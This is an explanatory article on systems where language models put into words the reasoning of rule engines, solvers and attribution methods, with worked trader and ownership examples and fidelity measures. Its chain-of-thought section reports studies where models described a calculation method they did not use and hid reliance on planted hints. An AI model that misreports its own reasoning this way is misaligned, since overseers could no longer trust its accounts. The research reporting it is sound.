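# Using language models to put into words reasoning done by another system

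## What does it mean for a language model to translate reasoning it did not do?

Some AI systems use two kinds of program to answer a question. One works out the answer explicitly, by applying written rules, proving a theorem, searching through possible moves or finding the best value under a set of constraints. The other is a language model, a neural network trained to produce text, which puts the result into ordinary sentences. Researchers have tried this arrangement in finance, health care and regulatory compliance, where people usually have to justify decisions to others. It is attractive because people can inspect the process that produced the answer and readers get prose instead of formulas, but the prose may not match the process.

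### A trader makes $6.90

Baldazzi, Bellomarini and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Enterprise Knowledge Graphs with Large Language Models and Ontological Reasoning*, use an example small enough to check by hand. A toy market runs on three rules:

1. If a trader orders a position of some size, and the market is not closed at that moment, the market accepts the order.
2. If the market has accepted an order and the asset has a price at that moment, the trader holds a position worth the size times the price.
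3. If the trader closes the position later, the trader's return is the size times the new price, minus what the position was worth at the start.

A trader called EGTech opens a position of 0.3 units at time 1, when the price is $124, and closes it at time 9, when the price is $147. The market shuts at time 5, which does not matter here. A program applies the rules to these five facts and derives three new ones.

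| Fact | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| EGTech orders 0.3 units at time 1 | given |
| The price at time 1 is $124 | given |
| The price at time 9 is $147 | given |
| EGTech closes its position at time 9 | given |
| The market is closed at time 5 | given |
| The market accepts EGTech's order at time 1 | rule 1 |
| EGTech holds 0.3 units, worth $37.20, at time 1 | rule 2 |
| EGTech gains $6.90 | rule 3 |

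In plain language: EGTech ordered 0.3 units at time 1, and the market was open, so the order went through. At $124 a unit the position was worth $37.20. EGTech closed it at time 9, when it was worth $44.10, and so gained $6.90. (The figure of $44.10 is not among the eight facts, but rule 3 implies it.)

The answer that Baldazzi and colleagues print from their own language model is a little different. It gives the size of the position, both prices, the $37.20 and the profit, and it mentions that the order was accepted. It leaves out that the market was open. A trader would have little use for that fact, but an auditor checking whether the order should have gone through at all would need it, because rule 1 depends on it. The condition is also awkward to put into words, since the program treats the market as open because the data contain no record of a closure at time 1.

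### The parts and their names

The *reasoner* is the program that applies the three rules. The *verdict* is its result alone, a gain of $6.90. The *trace* is the eight facts and the record of which rule produced which fact. The *renderer* is the language model that writes the paragraph for the reader.

Because people ask questions in English and reasoners accept only formal input, there is often another component at the front, the *formaliser*, which converts the question. It too is often a language model. When a user asks how EGTech makes its profits, a language model first has to work out that the question concerns the derived fact about the $6.90 gain. The program then retrieves the part of the trace that leads to that fact. A language model can therefore handle both the input and the output of a system whose reasoning is done by something else.

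*Moxia* (Bruno, 2026) shows the formaliser's job more clearly. Moxia is a system for solving maths problems. One problem is to count the ways seven people can sit around a round table if no two of Pierre, Rosa and Thomas sit together. The language model reads the problem and writes down its type and two numbers, n=7 and k=3. Ordinary code does the rest. It counts 3! = 6 ways to seat the four unrestricted people and 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways to place the other three in separate gaps between them, then multiplies to get 144.

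Moxia also provides an example of a *certificate*, which is evidence, issued along with a verdict, that a simple independent program can check. For many answers, the system writes a theorem in Lean, a language for formal proofs, and Lean's own checking program accepts or rejects it. On a test of 5,000 problems, whose types Bruno had used in building the system, Moxia answered 4,780 correctly. Of those answers, 3,142 carry a theorem, and all the theorems pass. In the first full check, seven theorems had failed, including two false statements attached to correct answers. Checking certificates can catch such errors, which are hard to spot by reading.

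The reasoner in the trader example is a *rule engine*, one of several kinds of reasoner. This program applies if-then rules to a store of facts, adds the conclusions to the store, and repeats until it produces nothing new. The store is often a *knowledge graph*, which holds facts as things and the relations between them. In another example from Baldazzi and colleagues, the things are companies and the relations are shareholdings. The rules add a new relation, "controls", wherever one company commands more than half of another's shares.

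A *solver* takes a problem written in a formal language, usually as logical formulas or constraints, and searches for values that satisfy all of them or establishes that none exist. A typical verdict is the single word "satisfiable". *CPUNeSy* (2026) lists several systems, including Logic-LM, LINC and SatLM, in which a language model writes the formal problem and a symbolic program runs it. The language model's step is the weak point because, according to *CPUNeSy*, a formula can be well formed and still assert something that the original text does not support. *Prove What You Can* (2026) notes that when a system formalises a whole problem at once, a mistranslation in any part of the input makes the attempt fail.

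The system that does the reasoning can also make mistakes. In a case Bruno reports, Moxia had to find the chance of rolling more than 4 on a fair die. The language model transcribed the question correctly, but the code had no branch for "greater than", fell back on a count of zero, and returned 0 instead of 1/3. Even an accurate account of that run would have described faulty reasoning.

*Feature attribution* is a looser fit because it gives a renderer no steps to report, only a list of numbers for how much each input pushed a prediction up or down. The usual method is SHAP, which averages each input's contribution over all possible combinations of inputs. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) applies SHAP to a statistical model that predicts which loan applicants are bad risks. An applicant cannot do much with a SHAP value of +0.135, so a language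 model turns the list into a letter that reads like an account of reasoning. One letter gives the loan's length as the biggest mark against it, 48 months compared with an average of about 18 for approved applicants.

### How this differs from a model explaining itself

Language models also produce explanations without a separate reasoner. Most can write out their steps before answering, a practice known as *chain of thought*, and the steps often look just like a trace. But the same network produces both the answer and the account of it, and nothing forces the two to agree.

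When researchers traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59, they found that it relied partly on something like a memorised lookup table ("add something near 36 to something near 60"). Asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects this and many similar findings. In one experiment, researchers rearranged multiple-choice questions so that the right option was always in the same position. The models often picked the option in that position and never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning. In another, researchers planted an answer in the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

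Both of those are models from early 2025, and Barez and colleagues pass on a warning that tests with planted hints can overstate the problem. There is also decent evidence that written reasoning sometimes affects the answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that a small open model, Gemma-2-9B, had solved correctly. They altered one step of its written reasoning, cut the text off there, and made the model continue. On grade-school maths, the error reached the final answer in only 3.9% of runs, and the model mostly still got the right answer. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, the figure was 40.9%. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites other work finding that a chain of thought tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer.

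A chain of thought may help produce the answer or merely accompany it, and a reader can't tell which by reading it. Even the 40.9% figure is evidence only that the text influenced what came next. Jia and Mu treat whether the text describes the computation inside the network as a separate question.

In the trader system, by contrast, the trace exists before the renderer writes anything. The renderer is as opaque as any other language model, but that matters much less here because people can check whether its words match the eight facts without knowing why it chose them. Van den Bulck and colleagues make the same point about loan letters, which can be judged against the list of attributions as ground truth. A chain of thought has no such record to check it against, unless someone examines the network's internals.

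This advantage depends on how accurately the trace describes the system's reasoning. A rule engine records its steps as it takes them, but someone calculates a SHAP list after the statistical model has made its prediction. Even if a letter matches the list perfectly, we may still not know how well the list describes what the model did.

### Fifty years of programs that explain themselves

Putting a program's reasoning into words predates language models. MYCIN, a program built at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on treating infections by applying several hundred if-then rules. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe added a debugging command that displayed the rule currently in use as code in the programming language LISP. People at the weekly research meetings pointed out that if the rule were displayed in English, a doctor could see why the program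 was asking its question. Randall Davis later turned the command into WHY and added a companion command, HOW.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, first published in 1977, includes a sample session with the program MYCIN. MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism, lists the stain, shape and response to oxygen it has already established, and prints the rule it is trying to apply. Typing WHY again moves up to the larger goal that the rule serves, while HOW moves down to the grounds for a particular fact. When the doctor asks how MYCIN knows the result of the gram stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

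The English came from *templates*, fixed sentences with slots that a program fills in. MYCIN's rules used only 60 basic functions, and each function had its own template, so the program could translate any rule. MYCIN recorded its steps as a tree of goals and noted each rule that succeeded or failed. In today's terms, MYCIN had a reasoner, a trace and a renderer, and the renderer was too simple to add content of its own.

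Users still found the explanations lacking, and the wording was only a small part of the problem. One MYCIN rule says not to prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, points out that the rule omits the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. MYCIN could display the rule, but it had no information about the drug's chemistry or its effect on teeth. Some of the program's behaviour had no medical reason. When it considered one kind of meningitis before another, the reason was often that someone had typed those rules in first.

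Swartout, in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, found the same problem with a program that set doses of the heart drug digitalis. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows used it and asked questions aloud. Some asked how the program had calculated a figure, which the trace showed. Others asked questions such as why the dose should be reduced temporarily, which the trace could not answer. It showed that the program had multiplied by a reduction factor because the patient's calcium was high, but not that calcium, like digitalis, makes the heart more prone to dangerous rhythms. The programmer had needed that knowledge to write the code, but the program could run without it. Swartout compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

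The remedy in Swartout's *XPLAIN* (1983) was to have another program write the dosing program. That program started from medical facts and general principles, such as giving less of a drug when something in the patient makes its side effects worse, and recorded how each piece of code followed from them. The system could then use this record in its explanations. This worked, but the whole system had to be built around the need to explain it.

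Templates also produced text that was tedious to read. The program that Baldazzi and colleagues use to put traces into words writes statements such as "A controls 0.56 of B via B". Each clause is correct, but a page of them is close to unreadable, so the researchers pass the text to a language model and ask for a more readable version.

Hammond and Leake (2023) had argued for that division of labour as a general principle in *Large Language Models Need Symbolic AI*, soon after ChatGPT appeared. They wanted symbolic programs to establish the facts and draw the conclusions, with language models serving as "fluency components". They argued partly that language models are by design incapable of reliable reasoning, a claim that has not held up well. Bruno, writing three years later, grants that the best models do impressively well on mathematics, but objects that their confident wrong answers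 look exactly like their confident right ones. This seems a better argument for keeping a separate reasoner, since it does not depend on language models remaining weak at reasoning. The design is still used in *Δ1-LLM* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), where a prover constructs theorems and a language model turns each theorem and its proof into prose.

### Can anyone check the wording, and who decides?

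A template can print only what the trace contains, which is why Bruno keeps a plain program as Moxia's renderer. Replacing the templates with a language model gives up that guarantee. The model can drop a condition, as with the open market, and it can also add things that are not in the trace. A present-day model given the tetracycline rule would very likely know about the teeth and might mention them. The explanation would be better than anything MYCIN printed, and probably true, but it would include a reason the system never used, and the reader could not tell which sentence had been added.

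A recurring question is whether anyone can check the wording against the trace. A careful person can do this in a minute when the trace has eight facts, but real traces can be far longer, and most people who read the explanations never see them. This worry is old. Swartout objected to explanations stored as ready-made text because someone could change the program and forget to change the text, which would then no longer match what the program did.

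The other question is whether splitting the work this way shows people who makes the decision or hides it from them. In the toy market, this is fairly clear. Whoever wrote rule 1 decided that a closed market blocks an order, and the renderer plays no part in that decision. It is less clear in Moxia, where 2,781 of the 4,780 correct answers relied on a language model to transcribe the problem. The model does no mathematics, but it decides which number in a word problem belongs to which person or object. If it decides wrongly, the code may print a flawless derivation for the wrong problem.

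The issue takes another form in the loan letters. In the credit data used by Van den Bulck and colleagues, applicants are refused if their predicted risk is 25% or higher. The researchers chose their cut-offs to have enough refused applicants to analyse. A bank also has to choose a cut-off, for its own reasons, and a list of feature attributions doesn't include that choice, even though it decides the outcome for applicants near the cut-off.

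## How are such systems built?

Systems that explain a reasoner's answer all have to turn its trace into sentences, but they differ mainly in how much they leave to the renderer. At one extreme, a program fills in templates, as MYCIN did. At the other, a language model writes an answer using the trace, the user's question and extensive background material. Giving the renderer more freedom usually makes the text easier to read, but also makes it harder to ensure that the text is accurate.

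### From fixed sentences to free text

Fixed templates are the safest choice, but they produce the most awkward prose. Baldazzi and colleagues' template for the first trading rule reports that the trader sent an order at a certain time, and that "it is not true that" this is a time when the market is closed. This sentence includes the condition about the market, which their language model left out.

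Someone also has to write a template for every kind of fact, and the system has nothing to print when a new kind turns up. *Towards LLM-generated explanations for Component-based Knowledge Graph Question Answering Systems* (2025) gives these drawbacks as its reason for trying language models instead.

Much of the clumsiness comes from translating one rule at a time, so it is easier to fix than it looks. In *Template-based Explainable Inference over High-Stakes Financial Knowledge Graphs* (2024), Colombo, Baldazzi and colleagues analyse the rules before any data arrive to find the finite set of patterns in which they can combine, then use those patterns to produce fluent text. According to the researchers, the explanations read about as well as a language model's, are always correct and complete, and require no confidential data to leave the institution. All five researchers had also worked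 on the language-model pipeline of Baldazzi and colleagues, and they now warn that output of that kind may have critical omissions. *LLM Agents for Financial Knowledge Graphs* (2026), a survey from November, still describes the same method of finding patterns and filling templates with facts from the proof.

A compromise is to have a program write a clumsy sentence and a language model tidy it up. Vaidya, Grimm and colleagues do this in *Ontology-Grounded, Reasoner-Verified Benchmarks for Evaluating LLM Reasoning in Scientific AI* (2026) to produce exam questions from ontologies, which are formal dictionaries that define each term in logic. The text describes a definition rather than a chain of reasoning, but the technique is the same. One ontology, for materials science, defines a grain boundary as something with exactly two members, each a crystal with some angle of misalignment. The system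 makes decoy answers by slightly altering such definitions, and a reasoner checks how each decoy relates to the original. One decoy changes only the number, from exactly two such crystals to *some* such crystal.

DeepOnto, a rule-based program, puts this decoy into words as "something that member of crystal that has some relational quality angle of misalignment". GPT-4.1 then rewrites it, and the new version begins "something that has some member that is a crystal". This is clearly better, but the model has little room for error because the decoy and the right answer differ by a word or two. If the rewrite had changed "some member" to "two members", the question would have had two right answers.

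Vaidya and colleagues limit the model's freedom by giving it the logical formula along with DeepOnto's sentence. They tell it to keep all concept names and prescribe a phrase for most logical symbols. But DeepOnto, a rule-based program, handles only part of the logic. When it returns an error, they have the model ignore the error and write from the formula alone, and one of the worked examples in the prompt is a definition with an exact number, like the one for grain boundaries. The model therefore has the most freedom with the expressions that DeepOnto can't handle.

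The results look good on the available evidence. A second language model, GPT-5.4, scored how precisely the text of each correct answer expressed its formula. Average scores for three ontologies ranged from 4.32 to 4.80 out of 5, where 4 means the wording is slightly imprecise but keeps the meaning. However, when a human expert rated 20 of the questions for overall quality, their ratings differed from the model's by 1.33 points on average, which is a lot on a five-point scale.

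Some reasoners don't leave a trace that anyone would want to read, tidied or not. An optimiser searches a huge number of possible plans for the best one, and a list of the plans it discarded would explain nothing. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, therefore construct a set of reasons after the fact. One of their optimisers recommends a degree plan, and the student can challenge it: why Cybersecurity and not Computational Finance? The system handles the challenge in five steps:

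1. It turns the student's wish into a constraint.
2. It adds this constraint to the original problem and asks for a plan at least as good as the recommended one.
3. If no such plan exists, it finds a smallest set of constraints that conflict with one another.
4. It arranges these in a "graph of reasons", in which templates give each constraint a meaning in words.
5. A language model writes the explanation from the graph.

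Suppose a student insists on taking a course in the second semester. The course requires another one first, and the university doesn't offer that prerequisite in the first semester. These three constraints conflict, but removing any one of them resolves the conflict. The system leaves out the rest of the syllabus, which is irrelevant to the explanation, before the language model starts writing.

The conflict can also include the demand for an equally good plan. In that case, the student's wish is possible but leads to a worse plan. "Impossible" and "worse" are easy to confuse in free text. Lera-Leri and colleagues report that language models without the graph may call an alternative infeasible when it is not. With the graph, the models included more of the relevant reasons and made fewer errors.

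*LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2025) also replaces hand-made templates with free text, this time to explain logic programs that a computer has learned. Language models, with validation from experts, rated the new explanations higher in quality than the templates. I would expect almost any fluent text to be rated higher, and an explanation can get a high rating even if it leaves out a condition.

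The least restrictive design also gives the model material from outside the trace. In the chat system described in *Reasoning in the Financial Space with the Vadalog System* (Baldazzi, Bellomarini and Sallinger, 2025), a model trained in the subject receives the derived facts and the steps behind them. It can define a term, answer a follow-up question or match its answer to what the user asked. Because of the outside material, an explanation can also include a true statement that the reasoner never used, like the blackened teeth in the tetracycline example.

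### The Vadalog pipeline

Vadalog is a rule engine that the Bank of Italy, the University of Oxford and TU Wien developed together. The pipeline that explains its conclusions, KGLM, uses several of these designs in a row. One of its tasks is to work out which companies control which others, using three rules:

1. A company controls the shares it owns.
2. If it controls another company, it also controls the shares that company owns.
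3. If it controls more than half the shares of a company, it controls that company.

If company A owns 56% of company B, and B owns 62% of company C, the engine derives six new facts. It does this by applying its rules to the two holdings until nothing new follows, a procedure database researchers call the *chase*. A controls 56% of B's shares, and so controls B. B controls 62% of C's shares, and so controls C. Because A controls B, A also controls that 62% of C, and so controls C too.

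The engine keeps a graph that links each new fact to the facts it came from. To explain why A controls C, the program starts at that fact and follows the links back to the original holdings, collecting four of the six derived facts on the way. The other two, about what B controls, are true, but the program leaves them out because the conclusion doesn't depend on them.

Users can ask about a conclusion by clicking on a line in a diagram or by typing a question. For typed questions, a language model, Llama 2 70B, identifies the fact that the user means. In *Please, Vadalog, tell me why*, Baldazzi, Bellomarini and colleagues add a check that the engine derived this fact before the program explains it. The check doesn't help if the model picks a fact that the engine derived but the user didn't ask about.

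A program then puts the four steps into words. It uses a glossary with a phrase for each relation, such as "controls" or "owns shares of", and joins the phrases into sentences of the form "Since … then …". Finally, the language model rewrites these sentences. The table compares the program's text with the language model's.

| What the fixed sentences state | What the rewrite keeps |
|---|---|
| A owns 56% of B, so A controls those shares | The 56% holding |
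| 56% is more than half, so A controls B | A controls B, but not the comparison with half |
| A controls B, and B owns 62% of C, so A controls those shares | All of it |
| 62% is more than half, so A controls C | All of it |

The model dropped the comparison, which is the third rule's condition, from an explanation only four sentences long. The rewritten report contains nothing false, and most readers could work out the comparison from the last step. Baldazzi and colleagues call the report highly accurate.

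KGLM then passes the rewritten explanation to a version of Llama 2 with extra training on the subject, which uses it to answer the user's question. The answer about EGTech's $6.90 came from this system, so the fact that the market was open could have been lost during either the rewriting or the answering. The omission is more surprising because the training examples include the question of why the market accepted EGTech's order, with the answer that the market was open.

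The researchers produce these examples by showing a language model the rules in words, with placeholders in place of names and figures, and asking it for questions and answers. A program discards any pair in which the model has invented a placeholder, then fills in the real values in the others. The model that writes the questions therefore never sees confidential data, and a person can review the questions because there are not many of them. The researchers found that the trained model still could not deal well with complex questions about why a fact held, so they added the step that fetches the explanation from the graph.

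That step applies only to questions about reasons. If a user asks what EGTech's position was worth at time 1, the system does not fetch the derivation, and the model answers from its training and the rules written in words. It gives the right figure, $37.20, and the multiplication behind it, but the user depends on the model to get the number right. Answers with and without a fetched derivation appear in the same chat window.

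As of September 2025, the Bank of Italy used none of these methods in its everyday work. *Datalog-based Reasoning for Banking Supervision*, by Bellomarini, Bernardini and colleagues, describes Kg4Vig, which the bank did use. The system applies Vadalog's rules to a graph of about 182 million companies, banks and people, and calculates direct and indirect ownership shares in around three hours. It explains its results with diagrams in which solid lines show the data and dashed lines show what the engine derived. An analyst can expand a chain of ownership one step at a time. The researchers describe textual explanations from language models as "a goal for our future work".

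### The "LLM sandwich"

KGLM has a language model at each end, one to interpret the question and one to word the answer. Elemental Cognition, a company that sells software of this type, calls the arrangement an "LLM sandwich" because a reasoning engine sits between large language models (LLMs). The company lists round-the-world travel planning, investment decisions and reviews of pharmaceutical literature among its applications.

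The language models on the input side do more here than in KGLM. They extract facts, rules and constraints from documents and from conversations with experts, and write them in Cogent, the company's programming language. Cogent reads like English, so an expert who can't program could in principle read a rule and object to it. This seems to be the design's most useful feature.

Elemental Cognition promises "provably correct" answers and complete transparency. The proof can cover only what the engine does with the rules it has. If a language model translates a regulation into the wrong rule, the engine will reason correctly from that wrong rule. The proof also doesn't cover the model that words the answer. The company's article gives no error rates for either of these language model steps. The company also says that the engine, the formal rules and the language models can all be trained together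 by a method that rewards good results. If they are, someone would have to reread the rules after the training.

### Moxia

Moxia uses a language model to process its input but not to produce its output. Its author, Bruno, built 5,741 task types, each for one form of maths problem. A task type normally has three parts: a text pattern that recognises the problem, a prompt that shows the model how to transcribe it, and a *handler*, a program that solves it with computer algebra.

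In the seating problem with Pierre, Rosa and Thomas, the words match the pattern for circular seating. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, supplies only n=7 and k=3, so the handler doesn't receive the three names. The handler derives 6 × 24 = 144. The 6 is 3! rather than 4! because rotating the whole table doesn't create a new arrangement, so one of the four unrestricted people can stay fixed while the other three change places.

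The handler records each step as it works, with the step's justification and result, and another program prints the record as prose. The printing program contains no language model and has no access to the original problem, so it cannot invent steps. As a result, the explanations can be meagre, with only one line when the handler applies a single formula. Ten of the correct answers in Bruno's main test have no derivation to print, so Moxia reports that the explanation is unavailable.

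For word problems, Bruno also lets the model first list the quantities and what each refers to, because small models tend to attach numbers to the wrong things. But the last line, the only one that reaches the handler, must contain the arithmetic still to do, not its result. For 4,356 of the task types, the handler can read the problem directly, so no model is needed.

On MATH, a standard set of 5,000 problems, Moxia got 4,780 right and none wrong, and left the other 220 unanswered. On the 1,187 algebra problems, the language model it uses got 159 wrong when working alone.

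Bruno points out that these figures are weak evidence of how Moxia would do on new problems, because the task types are designed to cover the forms of problem in the test. Earlier versions of the paper treated a subset of 500 problems as unseen, but Bruno has withdrawn that claim because the subset is part of the same test. Bruno also describes Moxia as more a catalogue than an engine. Only 13 task types are general methods, such as solving an equation, and they account for 14.5% of the correct answers. Their share falls from 35% on the easiest problems to 5% on the hardest.

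Bruno also tried Moxia on three sets of school-level word problems, which mostly fall to two general-purpose task types.

| Test | Problems | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 4,780 | 0 | 220 |
| SVAMP | 300 | 265 | 12 | 23 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 929 | 171 | 219 |
| GSM-HARD | 1,319 | 630 | 291 | 398 |

Almost a third of Moxia's answers on GSM-HARD were wrong, although the problems are generally simpler than those in MATH. Bruno attributes such errors to the transcription.

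### Knowing when not to answer

The last column of the table reflects a choice by Bruno, who regards a confident wrong answer as the worst thing a maths system can produce and designed Moxia to abstain at any of several points. Of the 220 abstentions on MATH, 109 happened because the model returned "unknown" or the system rejected its transcription. In another 80 the handler could not process the input, in 29 no task type matched, and in two a check on the result failed. When Moxia abstains, it reports to the user which stage stopped.

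Every component has to be able to abstain, as the bug with the fair die showed. Bruno fixed it by listing the conditions that the handler can process and making it abstain on everything else. The same rule now applies throughout the system.

Bruno also uses the record of abstentions to choose which task type to write next. While preparing a version of the paper in August 2026, Bruno added three task types in about two hours, which recovered about 17 problems. Before each change goes live, a program runs old problems through the new version to check that answers that were right before are still right.

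A model can also be too cautious. When Bruno put more than three examples of "unknown" into a prompt for a new area of maths, the model tended to give up on problems it could have transcribed. Bruno's favourite measure, the share of given answers that are right, leaves out these abstentions. A system could score 100% by answering one easy question and refusing the rest, so the measure is meaningful only alongside the number of abstentions.

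Renderers can also decline to give an explanation, although the language-model designs rarely do. Moxia prints no explanation when a derivation is missing. When DeepOnto fails, the system of Vaidya and colleagues has the language model write the sentence anyway. As a middle course, KGLM could easily show the user the complete but clumsy sentences that its model rewrites whenever the rewrite leaves something out, but it would need a way to recognise an unfaithful rewrite.

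## When is a translation faithful to the reasoning?

A system can't reject unfaithful rewrites until someone defines "unfaithful". The usual word for errors in generated text, "hallucination", doesn't help much. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separates faithfulness, or consistency with a given source, from factuality, or truth about the world, and notes that some researchers treat them as the same thing. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), researchers still haven't agreed on a definition, and the proportion of papers giving one has fallen steadily since 2021.

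### Text, trace, decision and world

When a separate reasoner works out the answer, an explanation can go wrong in three ways. The text may not match the trace, which is a failure of *rendering fidelity*. The trace may not match the process that produced the decision, which is a failure of *trace fidelity*. Or the decision may be wrong because the rules or the facts were wrong.

The decision, the trace and the rendering can each be good while the other two are bad. Only the rendering is good if a bank refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid it, and its letter accurately reports attributions that misrepresent the bank's model. Only the trace is good if a rule engine keeps a perfect log but uses another customer's income, and the letter misquotes the log. Only the decision is good if the bank is right to refuse a loan, but its attributions are unreliable and its letter garbles them.

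An accurate rendering of bad reasoning can be dangerous. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, tested a reasoner on 228 statements about the safety of medicines, from which it inferred 712 more. Its conclusions included that opioids are not addictive and that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma. A faithful renderer would pass both on to a doctor, with the grounds for each. The text should report the inference and attach a warning, because a silent correction would hide the fault from the people who could fix the rules.

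Trace fidelity is more of a problem for feature attributions than for rule engines. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) measures how often each input pushed a credit model's predictions in its more common direction. For the applicant's income, the figure was 53%, about the same as a coin flip. Some of this variation is legitimate, since income can raise the predicted risk when the loan is large and lower it otherwise. But the system averages the sizes of its attributions and discards their signs, so the language model gets no information about how reliable the direction is. A sentence such as "your income increased your risk" may therefore report a direction that isn't stable.

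Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, compare such texts only with the SHAP table, and they state their assumption that the table is right. That assumption is hard to test because there are several tests and they can disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, analyse eight. One checks whether a prediction holds when the model is given only the features that the explanation names, and another checks whether the prediction weakens when those features are removed.

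A lender might refuse anyone with a past bankruptcy or an unpaid debt, and an applicant might have both. An explanation that names only the bankruptcy passes the check that keeps only the named features, because a bankruptcy is enough for a refusal, but it fails the check that removes those features, because the debt would still lead to a refusal. Shanklin and colleagues argue that people must settle what an explanation claims before asking whether the claim is accurate.

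### Reasons worked out afterwards

Lera-Leri and colleagues work out the reasons for a degree plan after the optimiser has produced it, so those reasons don't record how the optimiser found the plan. For example, a student might ask why Programming Fundamentals is not in semester 4. The degree lasts six semesters and starts in autumn, so semester 4 is in spring. Two later courses require Programming Fundamentals and are taught only in spring, so the student could not take either before semester 6. At least one of them must come before Operating Systems Programming, a compulsory course taught only in autumn, so the student could not take that course before the degree ends.

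This explanation uses eight constraints, and dropping any one of them would remove the conflict. The solver's search for the best plan may not have involved anything like this argument. There can also be several minimal sets of conflicting constraints, and the software returns only one, so the same plan can have several equally valid explanations.

"Because" here means that no plan can have Programming Fundamentals in semester 4 under these rules. This is a claim about the problem, not about how the program searched for a plan. It is what the student wants to know, and people can check it without knowing how the search went. An engineer investigating why a solver returned a bad plan needs the record of the search.

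Some solvers log a proof as they work. In *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations*, Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues (2025) turn such proofs into explanations by editing them heavily. They remove steps about variables the software introduced for its own use, replace the software's constraints with the ones the user wrote, and discard reasons that a step doesn't need. Every remaining step is valid, but the solver did not take the steps in that form. The paper shows three different explanations of why a single Sudoku square must contain a 4.

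Sometimes there is no reason to give. In the degree example, semester 3 would have been just as good for Programming Fundamentals as the recommended semester, so there was no conflict to report. A language model without the constraint analysis accepted the question's false assumption and made up a reason, answering that semester 3 would "violate prerequisite timing" for other courses.

### Five faults in one short explanation

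The trader example is small enough to show the main ways a renderer can go wrong.

| Fault | Sentence in the text | Why it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | The position was worth $32.70. | The trace has $37.20. |
| Dropped condition | EGTech placed an order, so the market accepted it. | Rule 1 also requires that the market is not closed. |
| Invented cause | EGTech gained $6.90 because demand rose. | The trace has two prices and nothing about why they differ. |
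| Wrong dependency | The market accepted the order because EGTech held a position worth $37.20. | The position depends on the acceptance. |
| Changed certainty | EGTech probably gained about $6.90. | The rules give exactly $6.90. |

The dropped condition is an *omission*, a step or condition that the result depends on but the text leaves out. The invented cause is an *addition*, a claim that the trace neither contains nor implies. The wrong dependency is easy to miss because both facts in the sentence are correct and only the "because" is false.

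A translation can also sound more certain than it should. "The market was open" is the natural way to express the condition in rule 1, but it is a stronger claim than the data support. If a clerk forgot to enter a closure, it would be false even though "the data show no closure at time 1" would still be accurate.

In *Fine-tuning Large Enterprise Language Models via Ontological Reasoning*, Baldazzi, Bellomarini and colleagues (2023) asked a small model, trained on the trader example, how EGTech could hold a position worth $3 at time 1. The model answered that the price at time 1 is 10, which fits the arithmetic (0.3 × 10 = 3) but contradicts the recorded price of $124. The question may have been hypothetical, but the answer gives the price as a fact.

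### Counting the claims

Two fractions give a rough measure of rendering fidelity. *Precision* is the share of the text's claims that the trace supports. *Recall* is the share of the trace's claims that the text includes. Suppose a renderer writes:

> EGTech ordered 0.3 units at time 1, and the market accepted the order. The price was $124, so the position was worth $37.20. EGTech closed it at time 9 and gained $6.90, because demand rose.

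This translation contains seven claims: the order, its acceptance, the price, the position's value, the closing, the gain and the rise in demand. Six of them are among the trace's eight facts, so precision is 6/7 (about 86%) and recall is 6/8 (75%).

The two missing facts are the price at time 9 and the market's closure at time 5. Rule 3 uses the price to calculate the gain, but the gain doesn't depend on the closure. It does depend on the market not being closed at time 1, but that condition isn't among the eight facts, so a text could leave it out and still have a recall of 8/8. It would be better to measure recall against everything the result depends on, which means replacing the closure at time 5 with the absence of a closure at time 1. The text's recall would still be 6/8, but the result would depend on both of the missing facts.

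Precision is flawed too, because it depends on how claims are counted and treats all errors alike. "Because demand rose" could count as two claims, that demand rose and that this caused the gain, in which case precision is 6/8. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, notes that the number of errors in a text can depend on how one analyses it, and that some errors do far more damage than others. If a summary of a medical consultation wrongly reports that the patient was vomiting, it could affect the treatment, while the same mistake about the patient's wife probably would not.

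### Implied, left out or misleading

Suppose the text adds that EGTech made 18.5%. This is not among the eight facts, but it follows from the trace, because 6.90 ÷ 37.20 ≈ 0.185. "EGTech made 18.5% in eight days" assumes that the times are in days, but the data gives no units. "EGTech is $6.90 richer" assumes that there were no fees. A workable rule is to accept whatever follows from the trace by logic and arithmetic alone, and to treat anything that needs a further premise as an addition.

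This rule can seem harsh. A commenter on Reiter's post gives the example of a medical note that mentions type 1 diabetes, from which any doctor would infer that the patient depends on insulin. Under the rule, stating that inference counts as an addition unless the system's own rules include it. But a renderer allowed to fill in medical knowledge might also infer insulin dependence from type 2 diabetes, where it doesn't follow.

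The loan letter in Van den Bulck and colleagues' paper shows how natural an unsupported addition can sound. It advises the applicant that "the most impactful step" would be to ask for a much shorter loan, ideally closer to 18 months. The attributions divide the existing prediction among the inputs, but they don't show what the model would predict for an 18-month loan. Someone would have to run the model again to find that out.

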